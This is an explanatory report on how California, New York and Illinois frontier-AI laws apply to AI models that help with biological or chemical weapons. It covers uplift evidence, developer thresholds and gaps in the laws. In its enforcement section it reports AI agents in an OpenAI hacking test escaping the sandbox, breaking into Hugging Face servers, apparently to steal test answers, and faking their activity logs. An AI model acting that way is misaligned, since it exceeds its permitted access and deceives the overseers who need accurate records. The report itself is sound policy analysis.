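# Gaps in US State Law on Biological and Chemical Weapons Assistance by AI Models

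## What weapons assistance by an AI model is, and which laws could reach it

Weapons assistance is output from an artificial intelligence (AI) model that helps a person make, obtain or release a biological or chemical weapon. It can be a chatbot's answer, a plan that a model drafts and corrects over several hours, or a molecular design from specialised scientific software. Governments group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

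No state AI statute directly forbids a model from giving help with biological or chemical weapons. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers of the most capable models to publish and follow their own safety plans. Federal AI policy relies mostly on voluntary testing. Some older laws, including those on weapons crimes, negligence and export controls, may apply to a developer whose model helped someone work toward a weapon. Whether they do depends on who built the model, who was running it, where the user was, and whether anyone had been harmed by the time the authorities intervened.

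Assistance alone is a poor measure of danger. A chatbot that repeats a page of an undergraduate textbook has assisted its user, but the user could have read the same page in the book. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with other sources such as the internet. Uplift can't be measured until someone specifies who the person is and what they would otherwise have used. A law that banned assistance would cover even the textbook page. Banning uplift instead would avoid that problem, but a court would have to decide what the user could have worked out without the model, and specialists who run experiments on that question still disagree about the answer.

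### Chatbots, open-weight models and biological models

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on servers their developers control, so a developer can train the model to refuse requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and close users' accounts. The most capable of these systems are frontier models, which the state laws define as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Controlling the servers also lets a developer offer the same model to different people on different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security research must apply for Mythos. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sent questions about virology, toxicology and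 molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged in August 2026 that this made Fable unusable for professional biologists.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or cut off their access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, adds that users can remove many of the safeguards built into the model.

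Unlike chatbots, which give advice, biological models produce predictions or designs. Their developers train them on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, and researchers use them to develop medicines and predict how pathogens behave. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. One research team has used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, although the virus infects bacteria, not people.

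These categories increasingly overlap. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological software for a user who types requests in ordinary English, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this widens access. A statute that applies to only one of the two products may therefore not cover part of what happened when a person used both.

### How much help current models give

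Developers publish much of the evidence in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing. Anthropic sets out two thresholds in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing novel weapons could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, though it says nobody can be fully confident whether a model meets that threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

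The ratings behind that judgement varied considerably. Specialists worked through scenarios with a version of the model without its usual safeguards, then scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts could offer). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers found guessed figures, errors of scale, and optimism that lasted until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. This weakness matters most for novices, who are the focus of CB-1. On a multiple-choice virology test, by contrast, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Such scores are easy to collect but may overstate what a beginner could do with the model.

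Anthropic has found the CB-2 question harder to settle as its models improve. In June 2026 it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 records a yes for CB-1 and a no for CB-2, as for Mythos 5.1, and the November card for Mythos 5.2 records the same. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who regularly reviews these cards, quotes the November card's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted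 to know what number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

OpenAI rates models on its own scale, where "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating (Fortune, 2025). GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, remains at High for biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the same model at Critical, a more serious level, for cybersecurity. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first Google DeepMind model to set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and Bengio and colleagues report that the company responded with extra safeguards.

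Much of this is precaution. When OpenAI first applied its High safeguards and Anthropic first applied the equivalent, both companies said that they lacked definitive evidence of the dangerous capability but could not rule it out. Being unable to rule out a capability is a sensible reason to add a filter, but it would do little to prove in court that a particular model gave a particular person meaningful help.

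Controlled trials should give better evidence because they measure uplift directly. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without, and graders compare the results. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, people using models without the relevant safeguards got substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with people who had only the internet. Earlier trials had found small effects or none, and most of the results were not statistically significant. But those trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested were soon outdated. In an April 2026 trial, participants working on a virology task with Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the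 system card. The summary doesn't mention an internet-only group, so the result shows an improvement over the earlier model but not how much either model helps beyond a search engine.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the risk is hard to measure. The most realistic experiment would have people try to make a weapon, but running it or publishing the results could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the substitute task resembles making a weapon. Governments classify relevant data, and developers withhold some results because publishing them could help an attacker. Most tests cover a single tool, though a real project might combine several. In one study an OpenAI model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but an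 attacker would also have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complicated procedures by hand. Some experts think those obstacles would defeat most novices. Specialists also disagree about whether beginners or trained people gain more from a model. Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

Evidence from actual use is even thinner. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse it had disrupted since the previous December. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological case studies in the report. The company banned accounts. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic could not establish whether the research was legitimate or nefarious, because the work that leads to a vaccine can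 also help to engineer a pathogen. The cases therefore show that people made worrying requests, but they are weak evidence that anyone was trying to build a weapon. A prosecutor with the same chat logs would face the same difficulty and would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

### Four kinds of legal duty

A legislature's bluntest option is to forbid an outcome, such as possession of a biological weapon or the release of a model that helps someone build one, and punish whoever brings it about. Such crimes usually require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge. A person assembling a weapon ordinarily has it, but a company whose software answered that person, along with millions of others, ordinarily does not know what that user was planning. A legislature can lower the requirement to recklessness, or drop it and impose a civil fine, but the law must then specify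 how much help is too much, which is hard to draft because a model's help is hard to measure.

A duty of care avoids some of this by judging the developer's conduct. It requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and a court asks what a careful developer would have tested, filtered or held back. A company that took those steps may owe nothing even if a weapon results. An injured person usually enforces the duty by suing, and must show both the injury and that the company's carelessness caused it. If police stop a plot early, there may be nobody who can sue. Legislatures can also write the duty into a statute and have a public official enforce it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes Colorado legislation that put a duty of care on AI developers, though it covered automated decision-making, not weapons.

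Disclosure laws require less of developers, who must tell the public or a regulator what they test for, what they found and what has gone wrong. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, favoured this approach under the motto "trust but verify". They wanted companies to publish safety information, outside evaluators to check it, whistleblowers to have protection, and developers to report harmful events after release. They argued that governments know too little about these models to regulate them well, and that incident reports would show where existing powers suffice and where an agency needs new ones. Starting with disclosure is reasonable, but a pure disclosure law penalises only silence or falsehood, so a developer that accurately describes weak safeguards has complied.

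The last option is to control transfers. These laws apply based on what is being transferred and who will receive it, and they can require a licence before a technology leaves the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export". Transfer control is the fastest of these tools because it requires neither injury nor intent to harm. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The page is only a secondary source for an event of that size. Whatever the directive's exact terms, the interruption was temporary, since by August Anthropic was again writing about Fable 5 as a working product.

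States and the federal government have different powers over these duties. A state has general authority to legislate for the health and safety of its people, which is the source of most criminal law, personal-injury law and consumer protection. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, but these include regulating interstate and foreign commerce, providing for defence and carrying out treaties, so it can regulate both exports and a nationwide market in chatbots. Under a doctrine called preemption, valid federal law displaces state law where the two conflict or where Congress has taken over a whole field. Courts can also strike down a state law that discriminates against interstate trade or burdens it too heavily, even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject. The First Amendment's protection of speech binds both levels of government. States have been more active than Congress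 in legislating on AI, with hundreds of bills in 2024 alone, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They see room for states to try new policies but want them to harmonise the results so that developers do not face a different rule in every state.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical situations separate the facts that determine whether these laws apply. In each one, the model does give weapons assistance, which sets aside the problem of proving that it did.

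1. **The arrested novice.** A person in the United States with no laboratory training gets help from a large company's chatbot. Police make an arrest before any harm occurs. The company had the conversation on its own servers and had filters in place that failed. No one has an injury to sue over, and the novice's intent may be plain while the company had none.

2. **The home user.** A person downloads an open-weight model from a smaller developer and runs it on a computer at home. The developer never sees the questions and cannot recall the model. If it owes any duty, that duty must attach to what it did before or at the moment of release, and its size may put it outside laws written for the biggest companies.

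3. **The biological model user.** A person uses a specialised model to produce a biological design. The tool might come from a university laboratory with no commercial product at all. The output is a sequence or a structure and reads nothing like an instruction, and the person using it may well have scientific training and a plausible research purpose.

4. **The user abroad.** A person in another country gets help from a chatbot that a US company runs on US servers. The user may never enter the United States, and any weapon would take shape outside it. State officials have little hold over such a person, and for the company the legal question shifts from what its model helped someone do to whether the answer itself was an export.

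## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

The first of the three laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York legislators rewrote the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, before it had taken effect. Illinois came third with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duty by another year.

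The three texts share most of their wording. All concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the danger that a model contributes to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Each lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon first among the ways a model might do so. Legislators clearly had weapons assistance in mind when they wrote the duties that follow.

### The duties in order

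A large frontier developer, meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework. The important ones for biological and chemical weapons are the thresholds a company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies when a model crosses a threshold, its review of those mitigations before release, and its use of outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

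The list sets the topics a company must cover but leaves the content to the company. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's "High" rating both fit the requirement to define thresholds, but each company chose where to set its own, and a much higher threshold would have covered the topic just as well. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. It requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

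Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report, so the cards Anthropic and OpenAI already publish may satisfy this duty. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

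Companies may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Redacting weapons-related test details for public safety makes sense, but it also removes the information an outsider would need to check the company's conclusion.

**Internal-use summaries.** A company's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company picks the schedule and informs the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these filings could become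 a formality, with companies reporting every quarter even when nothing has changed. A company that carried out no assessment in a given quarter could also argue that it had nothing to send, because the duty covers "any assessment".

**Incident reports.** Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, a category mostly limited to events that have already hurt someone. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require disclosure within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

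The public will see little of these reports because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for trade secrets. Each state must also produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

**No false statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The wording does not limit this duty to the documents the acts require, so a company that advertised strong biology filters in a blog post while its own tests showed them failing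 could break the law, even if its framework had never promised filters.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly, and pass disclosures to officers and directors each quarter. Both states require the channel, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's SB 53.

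If a California employee sues over retaliation and shows that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But few employees qualify for this protection. Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A product engineer who happens to discover a broken biology filter is probably not covered and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois deals with this by amending its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach of the act in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

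### Where the three laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
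| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private suits | Only the attorney general can seek the fine; employees can sue over retaliation | The act creates none | The act creates none |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

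All three penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report, disclose incidents and avoid false statements, but it cannot be fined under these sections for failing to do so.

Of the three states, New York gives its regulator the most room to add requirements. The regulator can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring further reports, such as on what happened after an incident. In principle, it could use its rulemaking power to require more information about weapons testing without new legislation. But the power concerns reporting and publication, so it would be a weak basis for ordering a company to install a particular safeguard. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay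 for the regulator's running costs. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar filing rule.

The largest substantive difference between the states is Illinois's audit requirement. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company, and it may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published material and must report whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could therefore discover that a biology filter had not run as the company promised in its framework, but the report does not have to assess whether that promise was adequate.

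From January 2027, Illinois requires a large developer releasing a model there to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. California's law mostly closes this gap, because it already requires a framework from a company that sells the same model nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws together form a de facto national standard.

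Each state has also prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own. The Illinois provision could exempt a developer from the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable audits.

### The company's own plan as the legal standard

None of the three states limits how much weapons assistance a model may provide. Large developers write their own rules, and the attorney general can ask a court to fine one that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

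Suppose a company's framework promises a biology filter on any model that could significantly help an undergraduate make a known weapon. If the company releases such a model without the filter, it could owe California up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A competitor whose framework doesn't include a filter could release an equally capable model, follow its framework exactly and owe nothing. Each added promise gives a company another way to break the law, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague commitments.

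The acts place some limits on vagueness. The attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a "compliant" document, so a framework that omitted mitigations altogether would be open to challenge. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare plans. But the acts provide no remedy when a framework is clear and complete but weak.

A company can also weaken its framework. Suppose the first company decides that its biology filter frustrates too many paying scientists, and rewrites the framework to make the filter optional. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. "Competitors have released similar models without this filter" would be enough, provided it was true. Once the new version is in place, the company can release a model without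 the filter and still comply with its framework.

A company would still answer for breaking the old promise while it was in force, since nothing in the act says a later rewrite excuses an earlier breach. No provision settles what applies during the 30-day gap, when a company might adopt the weaker plan on the first of the month and leave the stronger one on its website until the thirtieth. An attorney general could argue that the published version still binds the company, or that leaving it online misleads the public. The company would reply that the act expressly gives it 30 days to publish the change.

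The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they reached certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Those promises did not cover biology filters, but they are the kind of commitment that is enforceable only while it remains in the company's framework.

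The size of the fine weakens the mechanism further. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The maximum applies per violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a promised filter was missing for six weeks, a court might find one violation or thousands.

### The arrested novice under these laws

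In the first test case, a large company's chatbot helps a novice despite its filters, and police make an arrest before any harm occurs.

A California official would first check what the company promised in its framework. If the company promised to run filters and did so, it has probably complied, even if the filters failed. But if it also promised, for example, to review flagged conversations within a day or retest the filter after each update, and staff skipped those steps, the attorney general could seek a fine without proving that the lapse caused any harm. This is an advantage over a negligence suit, which requires an injured person.

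The transparency report gives the state weaker grounds for enforcement. A summary that accurately described imperfect filters would comply. A claim that the filters were reliable might break the rule on false statements, but the company could defend itself by showing that it believed the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds, such as earlier test results.

SB 53's incident reporting requirements would probably not apply. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as a critical safety incident only once the harm has happened, and here it has not. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. A company that found the conversation in its logs before the arrest would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state or the police, though it might do so anyway, and other law might give it reasons to.

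A member of the company's risk team who had warned that the biology filter was easy to defeat could still go to the attorney general, if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. The attorney general would then have evidence about the company's practices, but could seek a fine only if the company had broken a promise, failed to provide a required document or made a false statement.

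The result would vary slightly by state and date. In New York from 2027, the same questions would arise, but the maximum fine for a repeat offender would be higher. In Illinois, the framework duty would not exist until 2028, after which the yearly audit might reveal skipped steps that no state official had noticed. In all three states, the company's liability depends on its paperwork and whether it followed that paperwork, and very little on how much the model helped the novice.

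### The stronger duties that legislators gave up

California nearly enacted a different law, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill SB 1047, which would have given developers of the largest models a duty of care to prevent mass-casualty harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would also have made companies assess whether their models might kill large numbers of people or disable essential public systems, undergo yearly outside audits, and keep the ability to shut a model down. One committee version placed oversight under a Board of Frontier Models and started the audits in 2028, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

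Eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in a letter, calling its concerns "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leadership also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, has different requirements but also singles out the largest models, so the same objection applies to it.

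Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. It had already replaced SB 1047's shutdown requirement with a duty to disclose whether the company could shut a model down. By September, legislators had removed the audits. The Assembly's analysis from that month shows that they also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm. They made internal-use assessments confidential and added the good-faith exception for false statements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One frontier developer, Anthropic,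 supported the bill.

New York initially went further than California. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from weapons assistance. Of the measures the three states have considered, this came closest to a direct prohibition. In the first test case, New York's attorney general could have argued that releasing the chatbot with such weak filters was unlawful, regardless of what the company's framework promised and even though police had prevented any injury. The argument might have failed, because a jury would have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable using evidence as unsettled as the uplift trials. The March 2026 amendment repealed the entire article and replaced it with text close to California's, so courts will not decide that question.

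The statement of purpose retains some of the older approach. Legislators in both California and New York declared there that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not include due care among the developers' duties.

### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

The clearest public test of SB 53 has involved hacking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off. AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

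At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the act, one type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The act exempts only tests designed to elicit that deception, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it explained that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. There was at least an argument for requiring a report, and the state's decision not to make it suggests that officials will read the reporting duty narrowly.

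At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since served a subpoena on OpenAI, on 29 September, as part of a formal investigation that covers the Hugging Face incident, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office also said it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general, so SB 53 may be only one of the statutes involved, or may turn out not to matter. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers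 have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks. SB 53 does not impose that responsibility in those terms. To hold OpenAI to it, Bonta would have to show that the company violated its own framework or made a false statement, or rely on another body of law.

The office's capacity for this work is growing. In February, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme while investigating sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. That investigation does not concern weapons assistance. Until an attorney general sues over a framework, nobody will know how specific a promise must be for a court to enforce it.

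### Disclosure or required safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 for requiring no particular mitigation. The statute requires a developer to describe how it applies mitigations, but it does not specify any that a dangerous model must have. The criticism is especially strong for biological and chemical weapons, because the leading companies already have safeguards against helping users make them. A legislature could require large developers to have a tested safeguard against weapons assistance and let each company decide how to design it.

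Supporters of stronger duties now cite the Hugging Face attack as an example. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that sponsored SB 53, said that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now call for a stronger SB 53. Wiener and Calvin are judging a law that never took effect, and both have a stake in those judgements. A duty of care might have made OpenAI contain its test better, or led to several years of litigation over what "reasonable" meant.

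Others want transparency first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors take up the approach of the same name that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California's governor. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect SB 53 to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

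This is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute now. Specialists disagree about how much models help novices, and a legislature that set a number this year would probably regret it by next year. It is a weaker argument against a duty of care, which requires no number and can become stricter as the evidence improves. The drawback of such a duty is that companies would not know in advance exactly what a court would accept.

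The evidence argument also works only if the state receives evidence. On weapons assistance, the state gets frameworks and summaries that the companies write themselves, and none of these laws requires an outsider to check them until the Illinois audits begin. Incident reports should provide an independent test of whether safeguards work, but there will be few of them until a weapon has hurt people. California could go years without receiving a report about a chatbot that helped a novice whom the police caught before anyone was hurt. The cases that Anthropic published in September were voluntary disclosures. Ziosi and co-authors accept that SB 53 should not be the last step, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For biological and chemical plots, that would mean reporting failed attempts.

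Published frameworks could also be used as evidence in injury lawsuits, separately from the penalties in the three acts. Each act leaves duties under other laws intact. If one developer's framework includes a tested biology filter and another's does not, a lawyer for an injured person suing the second developer could show a jury the first framework as evidence of what a careful company does.

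## Which models, developers and harms the state AI laws leave out

A few definitions limit the duties in the three acts. A framework need only address catastrophic risk, a developer need only assess its frontier models, and the attorney general can fine only large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's, so a harm that falls outside one act generally falls outside all three.

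### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, "will materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list. One item is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The other items are cyberattacks and serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, and escaping control.

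None of the acts defines "expert-level", which could describe either the answer or its effect on the user. If a chatbot teaches a routine laboratory skill to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, a specialist would find the answer elementary, yet it might be the help this person most needed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, explains that the listed capabilities would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. On that reading, a court would ask whom the user would otherwise have had to consult, and elementary tutoring would not count. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is looser, because a model could meet it by giving help that a good teaching assistant could have given.

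A court would also need witnesses to explain what an expert could do, and the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed about that.

The phrase "creation or release" does not cover a model's help with buying or stealing a finished weapon. Help with ordering ingredients is closer to creation, though finding a seller may take no expertise.

A model can "materially contribute" without being the sole cause, but it must do more than be present. A chatbot probably has not contributed materially if it translates one page of a trained chemist's working plan, but it probably has if it finds the mistake that made a novice fail for months. The acts don't specify whether saving time is enough, as when a skilled team would have succeeded anyway but finishes three weeks sooner with a chatbot's help. They do address software used in combination. A frontier model that only starts a biological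 design program at the user's request would probably fall outside the definition, but one that chose what to design and judged the results would probably meet it.

The threshold of more than 50 casualties probably limits what a developer must report after an attack more than what its framework must cover beforehand. Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot's help to release a chemical that seriously injures 30 people. The developer's framework still had to cover that danger, because a model that can help injure 30 people can probably help injure 60. After the attack, though, the developer must report only "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The natural reading is that it need not report the 30 injuries, because the risk of more than 50 casualties never materialised. An attorney general could reply that the risk materialised when the attacker used the model's dangerous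 capability, and that "harm" has no minimum. The natural reading seems stronger, because the acts define the risk by the size of the loss. Property damage could still make the attack reportable if decontaminating the site cost more than $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price would not count, because the acts exclude lost equity value.

"Single incident" is even harder to interpret. If one person carries out five attacks that each seriously injure 20 people, and each attack counts as an incident, none reaches the threshold. But the acts refer to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, so a lawyer could argue that the incident is the episode of assistance, and that one long conversation leading to all five attacks injured 100 people. Neither reading would cover a model that helped 60 unconnected people poison one victim each. The phrase is easy to apply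 to a contagious disease, because a single release could cause every infection.

### Public facts and assembled plans

Under all three acts, a risk is not catastrophic if the information behind it is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", as long as the public source is not itself a foundation model. The repeated textbook page clearly falls within this exclusion. California legislators added the exclusion in the final amendments to SB 53, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. It applies the idea of uplift described earlier. Bommasani and colleagues had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

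The exclusion is harder to apply when the public facts are scattered. A model might take one useful fact from each of 40 published papers, put the facts in order, drop those that do not suit the user's equipment, and explain what to do when a step fails. The developer would argue that every fact was public. The state would answer that the plan was not, and that the exclusion requires a similar form as well as similar content. The Assembly committee supports the state's position. It contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that "can synthesize that information and guide a user". The committee also cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Many textbooks probably contain a list of names like that,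 but they are much less likely to contain guidance that an untrained person could follow, which the chatbots also produced.

The state has the better argument about assembled plans, but it might struggle to prove its case. It might have to show that no public source anywhere contained a similar plan, and the evidence would be dangerous to publish. The wording also leaves unclear whether a paywalled journal article or a leaked document is "publicly accessible". If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a website, a developer could argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model. If that argument succeeded, one company's failure would excuse the next company's.

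The exclusion covers only information. If an agent runs design software or places orders for its user, its developer could not rely on the exclusion for those actions, even if the instructions were publicly available. Federal export rules have a similar exclusion for published information, with its own limits.

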